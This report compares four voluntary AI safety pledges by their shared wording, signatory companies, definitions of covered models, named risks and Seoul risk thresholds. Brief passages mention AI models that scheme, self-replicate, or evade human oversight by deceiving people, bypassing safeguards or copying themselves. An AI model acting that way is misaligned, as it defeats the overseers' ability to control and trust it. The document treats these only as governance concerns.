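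Shared wording links the Seoul text to the British paper specifically, not only to company policies in general. The paper suggests that companies explain "how, if at all, third parties are involved" in managing risk. In paragraph VIII of the Seoul text, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" are involved. The two definitions of frontier AI are also almost the same, except that the Seoul drafters changed a reference to "today's" most advanced models.

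The account needs one correction, because the two parts aren't entirely separate. Paragraph III includes the phrase "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". "Unreleased model weights" also appears in the White House list, and "robust security controls" appears in the heading of the sixth Hiroshima action.

| Phrase | First appearance among these texts | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
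|---|---|---|---|
| "proprietary and unreleased model weights" | White House, July 2023 | Action 6 | Introduction |
| "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | White House, July 2023 | Action 3 | Introduction |
| "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | White House, July 2023 | Action 2, with "and user" added | Introduction |
| "lower barriers to entry" (for weapons) | White House, July 2023 | Action 1 | Absent |
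| "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" | White House, September 2023 | Absent | Absent |
| "match or exceed the capabilities present in" | UK paper, October 2023 | Absent | Definition of frontier AI |
| "how, if at all" | UK paper, October 2023 | Absent | Paragraph VIII |
| "internal accountability and governance" | UK paper, October 2023 | Absent | Paragraph VI |
| "the world's greatest challenges" | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Action 9 | Introduction |

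The Seoul promise to publish a framework partly copied existing practice. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". The Seoul text therefore turned an existing policy into a promise to governments for companies that already had a framework, and created a new task for the rest.

### Who wrote what

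Shared wording doesn't show who wrote it first. The July text is the earliest in this set, but the companies helped to negotiate it, and they or foreign governments may have supplied some of its phrases. According to the fact sheet in AGORA, the administration had consulted twenty governments by the July announcement, including Japan, the UK and South Korea, which went on to broker the later instruments. A phrase that appears in both the White House and Hiroshima texts could therefore have come from Japan.

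The British paper has the same problem. According to its acknowledgements, nine organisations, including the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and four Oxford academics contributed comments and suggested practices. The government also showed the document to the companies before publication. Any of them could have proposed the scaling practices that reappear at Seoul.

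A redline also doesn't show why the wording changed. The September qualifiers may have come from a new signatory's lawyers, one of the original seven companies or officials who thought the July text careless. Drafts, correspondence or interviews with the negotiators could answer the question.

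## Finding out which company accepted which pledge

A clause matters most for the companies that accepted it, whoever drafted it. Governments published lists of companies for the White House and Seoul commitments. For the Bletchley testing pledge, the only record is of whose leaders took part in a meeting, and the text of the Hiroshima code names no companies. "Accepted" therefore means something different for each instrument, and it means little for Bletchley and Hiroshima.

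### What acceptance means for each instrument

The White House list grew in three waves, the first two in 2023. On 21 July the administration named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fact sheet in AGORA describes them as "committing to" the eight points. Each company sent a senior executive to meet President Biden. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists all seven executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection. On 12 September the White House added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

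Apple "signed onto" the commitments on 26 July 2024, becoming the sixteenth company to do so, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). For all sixteen, the main public evidence of acceptance is an announcement by the administration rather than a signed document. This is good evidence, because a company named by mistake would have had strong reason to protest.

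On 21 May 2024, the British and Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations "have agreed to" the Seoul commitments. All but Mistral, Naver and Samsung also supplied a statement for the UK government's press release. Some of these statements are only loosely about the commitments, and those from Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu discuss AI safety in general without mentioning them.

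Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its page. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. They had three days to publish a safety framework, because the deadline was the summit in France, which began on 10 February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of what the signatories have published, covers the same twenty companies.

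The Bletchley statement names the leaders of ten organisations. The companies among them took part in the session and let the chair record their agreement with a general aim. The web page introducing the statement, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, says that the "countries and industry leaders represented at Bletchley Park" agreed to collaborate. A reader could wrongly take that to include every company at the summit. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations on the guest list, 34 of them technology companies. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and Tencent as attendees, but none of them is in the statement.

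Companies did not sign the Hiroshima code, so their acceptance has to be judged in another way. There are three possible signs of acceptance, and one is a promise to report. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which organisations answer questions about their practices. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists thirteen companies that had committed to take part. Twelve of them reported in the first round that April, and the other, Amazon, reported on 31 October.

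The report itself is a better substitute, because anyone can check that it exists. Its questions follow the code's eleven actions, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes it as a way for organisations to "demonstrate their alignment" with them. But the OECD neither reviews nor verifies the answers, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A company can also report without promising to follow the code. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company never makes that promise, and most answers refer the reader to its own Transparency Hub, usually to a part headed "Voluntary Commitments". The organisations that have reported also include a school, Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, which has done so twice.

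The weakest of the three is membership of the Partners' Community, which Japan launched in February 2025. It is for organisations that "support the spirit" of the Hiroshima process, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The group had 16 founding members, 26 members by October 2025, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), and 38 by March 2026, and the World Bank is one of them. Members do take on tasks, but these are things like seminars and websites. In the ministry's summary of the group's 2026 plan, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, Anthropic, Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce are among those that will share information about AI governance in this way.

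### The matrix

The table covers the 26 companies on the White House, Bletchley or Seoul lists and groups those with identical records. Dates show the month in which a company joined or first reported. The OECD column includes reports up to 19 November 2026. The last column relies on *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that is itself a partner. The page names 32 of the 38 partners, so a dash in that column is weaker evidence that a company is not a partner than a dash elsewhere is of absence from the other lists.

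| Company | White House | Bletchley statement | Seoul | First Hiroshima report | Hiroshima partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Jul 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | Apr 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Jul 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | Oct 2025 | Yes |
| Inflection, Meta | Jul 2023 | Yes | May 2024 | – | – |
| Cohere | Sep 2023 | – | May 2024 | Oct 2026 | – |
| IBM | Sep 2023 | – | May 2024 | – | Yes |
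| Nvidia | Sep 2023 | – | Feb 2025 | – | – |
| Salesforce | Sep 2023 | – | – | Apr 2025 | Yes |
| Adobe | Sep 2023 | – | – | – | Yes |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability | Sep 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Apple | Jul 2024 | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral, xAI | – | Yes | May 2024 | – | – |
| G42, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | – | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax | – | – | Feb 2025 | – | – |

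The table has no columns for the smaller instruments, because a company's absence from Canada's code, or from an accord on deceptive election content, is weak evidence of its attitude to the four core instruments.

The lists also show which companies joined but not whether any later withdrew. The National Archives keeps the White House pages "frozen in time", so Apple will remain the last company on that list. The matrix would not change if a company removed a pledge from its own website.

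### How far the lists overlap

The Jaccard index measures how far two lists coincide. It is the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1, and lists with no name in common score 0.

Nine companies are on both the White House list of sixteen and the first Seoul list of sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together the lists name 16 + 16 − 9 = 23 distinct companies, so the index is 9/23, or about 0.39. Apple accepted the White House commitments two months after the Seoul summit, so on the day of the Seoul announcement the index was 9/22, or about 0.41.

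The later additions to the Seoul list hardly change the result. Nvidia had already accepted the White House commitments, so it becomes the tenth company on both lists, while Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI add only to the combined list. The index is now 10/26, or 0.38.

| Pair of lists | Shared | Distinct | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House (16) and first Seoul list (16) | 9 | 23 | 0.39 |
| White House (16) and full Seoul list (20) | 10 | 26 | 0.38 |
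| White House (16) and Bletchley (9) | 7 | 18 | 0.39 |
| Bletchley (9) and full Seoul list (20) | 9 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Hiroshima reports (about 43) and White House (16) | 7 | 52 | 0.13 |
| Hiroshima reports (about 43) and full Seoul list (20) | 6 | 57 | 0.11 |

The brokers reached two rather different groups overall, as the index of about 0.4 suggests. But the index is lower when lists differ in length, so Bletchley and Seoul score only 0.45 although every company in the Bletchley statement later accepted the Seoul commitments. The index also doesn't show the sharp difference between the waves. All seven companies of July 2023 accepted the Seoul commitments, but only three of the eight that joined in September 2023 did (Cohere, IBM and Nvidia). Apple has not accepted them.

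The seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 are the only ones on all three lists of names, from the White House, Bletchley and Seoul. They are the core group, if that means companies that accepted every instrument with such a list. Five of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also submitted Hiroshima reports, while Inflection and Meta did not. The same five are the only ones of the seven known to belong to the Partners' Community.

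Which pledges a company accepted depended on whether governments approached it, as well as on its willingness. Governments kept approaching the same firms. The UK government published safety policies from exactly these seven companies a few days before Bletchley, and the testing statement then added only Mistral and xAI. A company outside this group, such as Adobe, may have had no chance to accept the Bletchley text. Any organisation can submit a report to the OECD scheme, so Meta's absence from it more probably reflects a choice.

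### Who is missing

Ten of the twenty Seoul companies never joined the White House list. Eight of them are based outside the United States: Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI in China. This isn't surprising, because the White House was negotiating mostly with American firms, though it did make exceptions. In 2024 it called the first fifteen companies on its list "leading U.S. AI companies", but one of them, Cohere, is Canadian, according to the list of signatories by country in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

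The other two are Magic and xAI, both American. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had announced itself only earlier in July 2023, which may explain why it missed the first wave. That is a weaker explanation for its absence from the second wave, two months later, and doesn't explain its absence from the third, because by then xAI had taken part at Bletchley and accepted the Seoul commitments. None of these lists shows whether the White House asked xAI and it declined.

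Six companies accepted the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Most of them are probably absent because the Seoul promises concern frontier models, and firms that mainly sell image software, data services or business applications have less to promise about those. But the Seoul brokers didn't apply this focus on frontier models consistently. They accepted Samsung, which is better known for phones and chips, and later Nvidia, which MLex describes as principally a hardware company. Apple is at least as plausible a candidate as Samsung.

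The widest gap is in China. MLex reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen and that the additions of February 2025 raised the number to three. DeepSeek, whose free model had shaken Nvidia's share price shortly before, was not among them. It was still not on any of the core lists at the latest dates available, December 2025 for METR's index and 19 November 2026 for the OECD's table. Tencent was a guest at Bletchley but accepted none of the four pledges. Counting countries hides this gap, because China counts as "represented" from May 2024, when only one of its companies had signed up.

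The Seoul promises made by MiniMax and Zhipu do not commit their shareholders. Tencent and Alibaba, which develop their own models, have both backed MiniMax, and companies from both groups have backed Zhipu.

### How the count goes wrong

Matching names exactly understates the overlap between the White House and Bletchley lists. The Bletchley statement lists "Amazon Web Services", "Inflection AI" and "Open AI", where the White House has "Amazon", "Inflection" and "OpenAI". It also lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, although DeepMind is part of Google. Exact matching finds ten companies in the Bletchley statement and four on both lists (Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft), for an index of 4/22, or 0.18. Counting by corporate group gives nine companies, seven of them shared, and an index of 0.39.

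The sensible rule is one entry per corporate group, but applying it takes some judgement. Adam Selipsky, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, represented Amazon at the White House in July 2023, so "Amazon" and "Amazon Web Services" clearly refer to the same acceptance. The Seoul press release lists "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single entry, so those two names also count as one.

Company names are less consistent in the Hiroshima reports. By 19 November 2026 the OECD's table held 60 reports under 48 different names, from about 43 organisations. Four organisations gave their names differently from one report to the next. For instance, "OpenAI" became "OpenAI Opco, LLC" and "Anthropic" became "Anthropic PBC". TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, and its subsidiary TELUS Digital reported separately. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which announced the first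 reports in April 2025, lists the Japanese telecoms group NTT as "NTT Corporation", but the table lists it as "NTT, Inc.", even for the report it filed that month. The announcement also names Rakuten twice, so its list has 20 entries for the 19 organisations in its text. CAIDP counts 17 for the same round because it leaves out two small organisations. One of the two reports it omits is from Palo Alto Research, which could be confused with Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Hiroshima partner.

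Press reports also contain errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen Seoul companies agreed at Bletchley to deepen access to their models, and wrongly attributes this to the Bletchley Declaration. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* refers to four developers that agreed to open their systems for testing before release. The official statement lists nine companies and includes no promise of access from any of them. The figure of four may come from separate understandings with particular developers, but anyone building a matrix from the two articles and the official statement would find three different counts for the same meeting.

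Inflection is the hardest case because the company changed but kept its name. Suleyman, its chief executive, represented it at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 he and much of its staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection still accepted the Seoul commitments two months later. In the UK government's press release, its co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the summit in France. METR's index lists Inflection among the companies that have not published a safety framework.

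Microsoft didn't take over Inflection's promises when it hired Inflection's people, but it had made the same ones itself. Dropping Inflection from both lists would lower the overlap between the White House and Seoul from 10/26 to 9/25, or 0.36, and reduce the number of companies on all three named lists from seven to six. Inflection should stay in a record of who accepted what, because it did accept. A study of conduct should flag it, since a low score for a company with hardly any model builders left is weak evidence of whether the pledge influenced firms that still had them.

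## Which models and which risks the pledges cover

Each pledge applies only to certain kinds of models, not to everything a company builds. A covered model is one that meets a pledge's own definition, and these definitions differ enough that one pledge can cover a model that another does not.

### How each text defines its models

The July 2023 clauses that have a scope limit apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The benchmark was "any currently released models", and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples. These clauses therefore covered no model that the public could use when seven companies made the commitments.

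That limit applies only to clauses that "mention particular models". Five of the eight commitments have such clauses, on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, AI-generated content and public reports. The limit doesn't apply to the promises to share information, research societal risks and apply AI to great challenges. The red-teaming promise is narrower still because it covers only "major public releases", so a company could keep a powerful new model for its own staff without red-teaming it and not break the promise.

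In September the White House changed the comparison, so that a covered model had to be more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suited the second round of companies, because Adobe or Salesforce might never build a model stronger than GPT-4, and much of what they promised might then never have applied under the July wording. Neither edition makes clear whether the new wording also applied to the first seven companies.

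The G7 addressed its code to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models and generative systems, but set no benchmark for deciding which systems qualify. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition so that the framework could adapt as the technology changed. Without one, though, a developer some way behind the leaders can't tell whether the code is meant for it.

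AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can handle many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Unlike either White House edition, this definition includes a model that only equals the best. Every mention of a model in the commitments refers only to frontier AI.

The Bletchley testing pledge covers "the next generation" of models, but the UK government did not define a generation. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which states had endorsed the day before, was more specific. Its definition of the frontier includes general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. A specialised system for designing proteins might therefore have counted as frontier AI at Bletchley, but it would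 not at Seoul because it isn't general-purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a single score could measure a model's capability. In this invented example, the industry's best model scores 100, a smaller company's best model scores 60, and that company's next model scores 70.

The new model is outside the scope of the July wording, because 70 is less than 100, but within the scope of the September wording, because 70 is more than 60. On a plain reading, the Seoul text excludes it because it doesn't match the best model. But the text refers to "the most advanced models" in the plural and doesn't specify how many models that includes. The Hiroshima code has the same ambiguity and doesn't use the word "match", but it probably excludes the model too. The wording of the Bletchley pledge doesn't settle whether the model is covered.

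Other releases produce different patterns.

| New model | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller company, best so far 60, releases a 70 | Out | In | Probably out | Out, unless "most advanced" reaches down to 70 |
| Rival, best so far 90, releases a 100 | Out | In | In | In |
| Leader, best so far 100, releases a 110 | In | In | In | In |
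| Leader, best so far 100, releases a cheaper 90 | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear |

The oddest result is in the last row, where the September wording covers the smaller company's model that scores 70 but not the leader's model that scores 90. That wording compares each model with the company's own previous best, so a leader could sell a range of strong models just below its best without the promises covering any of them.

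Deciding whether a model is "overall more powerful" also requires a way to measure power, and neither edition specifies a test or who should apply it. Models rarely beat their rivals at everything. If a model is better at programming but worse at translation, the company that built it decides whether it is more powerful overall.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed each company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024, using their own judgement to identify it. They justified assessing only flagships partly by the September wording and accepted that other models might also be in scope. This shortcut is sensible, but it would miss a company that tests its flagship carefully and its other new models hardly at all. The researchers also recommend fitting commitments to a company's place in the supply chain, because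 some of the firms that accepted the White House list largely do not develop models, and a firm that has never produced one has no "current most advanced model" to compare a new model against.

### What happens as models improve

The word "current" in the White House texts could refer to July 2023 or to the date of each new release. On the first reading, the pledges permanently cover any generative model stronger than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. On the second, the threshold rises as the industry's models improve. If the best score had risen from 100 to 150 since July 2023, a new model that scored 120 would be covered on the first reading but not on the second. The list of named models favours the first reading, while the word "frontier" favours the second because it suggests a limit that moves.

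The Seoul drafters adapted a British definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted at the time of Bletchley. The British text included the word "today's", which raised the same doubt about whether the threshold is fixed or moves as models improve. The Seoul text omits that word, so it more naturally describes a moving threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a chapter on regulating frontier AI, calls the Seoul definition only "a minor variation" of the British one. But if the British text meant the models of 2023, the difference between the two definitions grows every year.

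A threshold that rises as models improve keeps the number of covered models small and drops models that would once have counted as frontier. Whether this makes sense depends on where the danger comes from. A model that can give real help to someone building a weapon does not become safer because a rival has released a better one, though it may matter less if society has had time to prepare.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) defines frontier AI by danger rather than rank, which none of the four pledges does. It uses the term for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper calls this "a dynamic category". Better defences can take a model out of it, and more efficient training can bring in models that reach the same dangerous capabilities with less computing power. The paper acknowledges that binding rules would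 need a much more precise definition and that voluntary standards would benefit from one.

Lawmakers often prefer a fixed threshold for training compute, the number of calculations (floating-point operations) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used $10^{26}$. The scores in the worked example can't determine whether a model passes either threshold, because they measure what it can do, not its training compute.

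Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models such thresholds would cover. They projected the total computing power used for AI, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They compared fixed thresholds with a relative one, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecasts follow.

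| Year | Total models above $10^{25}$ by year's end | Total models above $10^{26}$ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The fixed columns are running totals, so they would rise even if companies released the same number of large models every year. But the yearly additions rise too. The medians imply about 22 new models above $10^{25}$ in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the relative rule catches about 15 every year. The 90% interval for the 2028 total is wide, from 103 to 306. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained all the actual counts. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, so the test is weaker support than one on new data would be.

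A steady count of covered models helps a regulator with limited staff. But Kumar and Manning point out that the better rule depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. Fixed compute thresholds also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), better data, optimisation and new model designs can raise capability without more compute. A company that reached a score of 100 with little compute might stay below the AI Act's threshold but still be covered by the Seoul definition. One advantage of a fixed threshold is that a developer can estimate its compute before training, whereas it can't know how its model will rank until the model exists.

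### The risks each text names

For a covered model, companies have duties only for the risks that the text addresses. The table shows where each text names a risk, and a dash means the text doesn't name it. The White House column applies to both editions.

| Risk | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing pledge | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Commitment 1 | Action 1 | – | – |
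| Nuclear weapons | – | Action 1 | – | – |
| Cyberattacks | Commitment 1 | Action 1 | – | – |
| Self-replication | Commitment 1 | Action 1 | – | – |
| Control of physical systems | Commitment 1 | Action 1 | – | – |
| Bias and discrimination | Commitments 1, 6, 7 | Actions 1, 3, 8, 11 | – | – |
| Privacy | Commitment 7 | Actions 1, 3, 5, 8, 11 | – | – |
| Harm to children | Commitment 7 | Action 8 | – | – |
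| Threats to democratic values | – | Introduction; actions 1, 8 | – | – |
| Disinformation | – | Actions 1, 8 | – | – |
| Environmental harm | – | Action 8 | – | – |
| National security, in general | Commitment 1 | – | Yes | – |
| Societal risks, in general | Commitments 1, 6, 7 | Actions 1, 3, 8 | Yes | Introduction, as a subject for research |
| "Severe risks", unspecified | – | – | – | Introduction; paragraph II |

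Of the eleven specific risks, the White House commitments list seven, the Hiroshima code lists all eleven, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts list none. Both official editions of the first White House commitment list only "bio, chemical, and radiological" risks, but Wang and colleagues add nuclear threats in their summary of it.

A pledge can also cover a risk in a clause that requires little of companies. Bias is on the White House red-teaming list, so companies promised to give it significant attention when they test a covered model. Privacy and children appear only in the seventh commitment, where companies "commit generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". The red-teaming clause and the seventh commitment both score 3 on the obligation scale, but an outsider can ask to see test results, while it is hard to know what to request as proof of advancing privacy. The G7 put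 privacy on its testing list and mentioned children only as a subject for research. Its testing advice also includes the phrase "as appropriate".

At Bletchley, governments and companies discussed testing models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks", according to the chair's statement. Six months later in Seoul, the companies promised red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" and a safety framework "focused on severe risks". The Seoul text mentions societal risks only in its introduction, where companies promised to prioritise research on them, and not in any of its eight numbered paragraphs.

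The Seoul drafters did not say which risks are severe. Companies must give examples of situations where a model would pose an intolerable risk, so in practice each company writes its own list. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, makes the same point about company policies generally, saying that laboratories "self-assign the scope of their safety policies". A company could treat large-scale discrimination as a severe risk, but the text does not require it to.

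The change matters most for the ten Seoul companies that never accepted the White House commitments, including Mistral, xAI and Zhipu. None of these four instruments commits them to testing for bias or specifically for biological weapons risks, because the Seoul text leaves out both the everyday and the catastrophic risks on the White House list.

### Should the list be short?

One argument for concentrating on a few severe risks is that attention is limited and should go to the worst outcomes. Governments made a version of this argument in the Bletchley Declaration. They called bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important", but covered them in one paragraph and gave frontier AI a separate one. In that paragraph, they said they were "especially concerned" about areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The definition in *Frontier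 AI Regulation* is based on the same priority.

The argument from testability starts with the closing notes of the Seoul text, which require that it "be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A breach is easier to assess for a capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, than for a harm that builds up over thousands of small decisions. Wang and colleagues found the privacy and children clauses "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge". Protecting children might mean stopping a model from generating abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot. They gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

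This evidence supports making commitments more precise more than it supports covering fewer subjects. Wang and colleagues want each commitment to specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, but they do not recommend dropping subjects. By that standard, "protecting children" is better than "severe risks" because it at least names who is at risk. Bias is reasonably testable, since researchers can compare how a model treats otherwise identical people from different groups.

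Their red-teaming results could support either side. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly documented tests covering every area on the White House list. Someone who favours a short list could conclude that this one asked too much. But the gaps are visible only because the list named the areas to test, and no one could run the same check on the Seoul wording. The count probably overstates the failure, because the September qualifier "where relevant" may excuse some of the gaps at firms in the second round.

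Critics objected to the narrower focus before Seoul. In *AI Safety Summit*, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch argued that the UK "did not need to throw even more weight behind the frontier risks narrative". It thought that governments should act as a counterweight to wealthy interests, and that technologists naturally prefer the newest technology to "duller – but more immediate – harms". The complaint was about the Bletchley summit, but it fits the Seoul commitments better, because the Bletchley testing statement did include societal risks.

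The reaction after Seoul was more mixed. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data was pleased that the discussion had expanded to include more known harms, and cited a British research fund for the "systemic" effects of AI on things like work and public services. So governments were paying to study wider harms at the same summit where companies promised less about them. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the new safety institutes to have more people who study how AI systems work in society. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which is better known for its warnings about extreme risks, said every risk needed serious discussion, whether speculative or already happening.

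People concerned mainly with extreme risks didn't agree about the Seoul text either. *Seoul's Global AI Summit*, by the campaign group ControlAI, called the commitments "broadly good" and said no measure stood out as missing, but objected that they weren't binding. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum regretted that there was "no mention of scheming, alignment, and control". Scheming is when a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and control means limiting the damage if it doesn't. The contributor also wanted the commitments to address companies' internal use of AI to develop more AI, a possible source of "lots of risk". A named list of severe risks would have let readers see whether these risks were included.

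Adding bias to the risks named in the Seoul commitments would not have satisfied the critics who care most about present harms, because the commitments would still have applied only to frontier models. An employer can discriminate with a model that scores 70 or much lower. To cover such models, the drafters would have needed something like the September definition of a covered model as well as a longer list of risks.

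## Risk thresholds and the promise not to proceed

Testing a model for dangerous abilities protects people only if the company acts on the results. Of the four core instruments, only the Seoul commitments have companies set thresholds in advance for when they must act.

### What came closest before Seoul

The White House text sets no risk threshold. Companies promised to red-team major new models and to report publicly on their safety tests, but not to hold a model back if the results were bad. The only cutoff in the text determines which models the commitments cover, and a model above it is subject to testing but need not be held back. A company that found its model could help someone make a nerve agent would have kept its red-teaming promise by running the tests.

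In the introduction to the Hiroshima code, the G7 told organisations not to develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Under the code's first action, testing and mitigation should aim to keep systems from posing "unreasonable risks". The prohibition in the introduction covers more kinds of harm than the Seoul one, but it is advice, and the G7 did not define "substantial" or "unreasonable" or tell companies to define them.

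The Bletchley testing pledge sets no risk level at which a developer should stop. In the Bletchley Declaration, states encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but set no conditions for going ahead. The UK's paper on emerging processes came closest in that period. It advised companies to set thresholds in advance and prepare to pause, though no company had to accept the advice.

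| Instrument | Level of risk in the text | Setting a threshold | Not proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | 0, absent | 0, absent |
| Hiroshima code | "Substantial" or "unreasonable" risks, undefined | 0, absent | 2, encouraged |
| Bletchley testing pledge | None | 0, absent | 0, absent |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks that the company would deem intolerable | 4, promised with a deadline | 3, promised |

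The Seoul commitments score 4 for setting thresholds because the thresholds belong in the safety framework, which had a due date. The promise not to proceed scores 3 because each company's framework, rather than the Seoul text, contains the test for it.

### The Seoul clauses, step by step

The first four paragraphs in AGORA's copy of the commitments describe a sequence of five steps:

1. Companies assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
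2. They set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and check whether a model has breached them or is close to doing so.
3. They explain how they will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or securing its weights.
4. They set out the process they intend to follow if a model's risks reach the thresholds. Under that process they continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below them.
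5. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

The limit therefore applies to the risk that remains after mitigation. Suppose a company could score risk from 0 to 100 and set its threshold at 10. A new model scores 50 without safeguards. If safeguards remove 90% of the risk, 5 points remain and the company may proceed. If they remove 70%, 15 points remain, and the company has to find better safeguards or stop.

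Real frameworks rarely contain such scores. Under the Seoul text, companies can define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, and the frameworks discussed below mostly use capabilities. A model that crosses a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, but the company breaks its Seoul promise only if it goes ahead when those safeguards leave too much risk.

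Each company sets its own thresholds. These "should" have input from trusted actors, including the government of the country where the company has its headquarters "as appropriate", and should fit international agreements which that government has joined. The UK government's press release stated this more firmly, saying that companies "will take input" from these actors. The text only recommends it, so a company could consult nobody without breaking a promise. The text also only recommends that companies explain how they decided on the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.

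Two other passages weaken the last step. Companies must always assess a model before deployment, but they need to assess it before and during training only "as appropriate", so a company might finish developing a model before discovering that it should not have. The introduction also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", provided they publish the changes and their reasons.

### The ministers' shared thresholds

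On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

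The ministers gave examples of severe risks, which the companies' text had not done. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission.

They also planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation. The UK government called this an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals for consideration before the summit in France. Their task was also smaller than the companies', because a threshold for severe unmitigated risk determines when a company should add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

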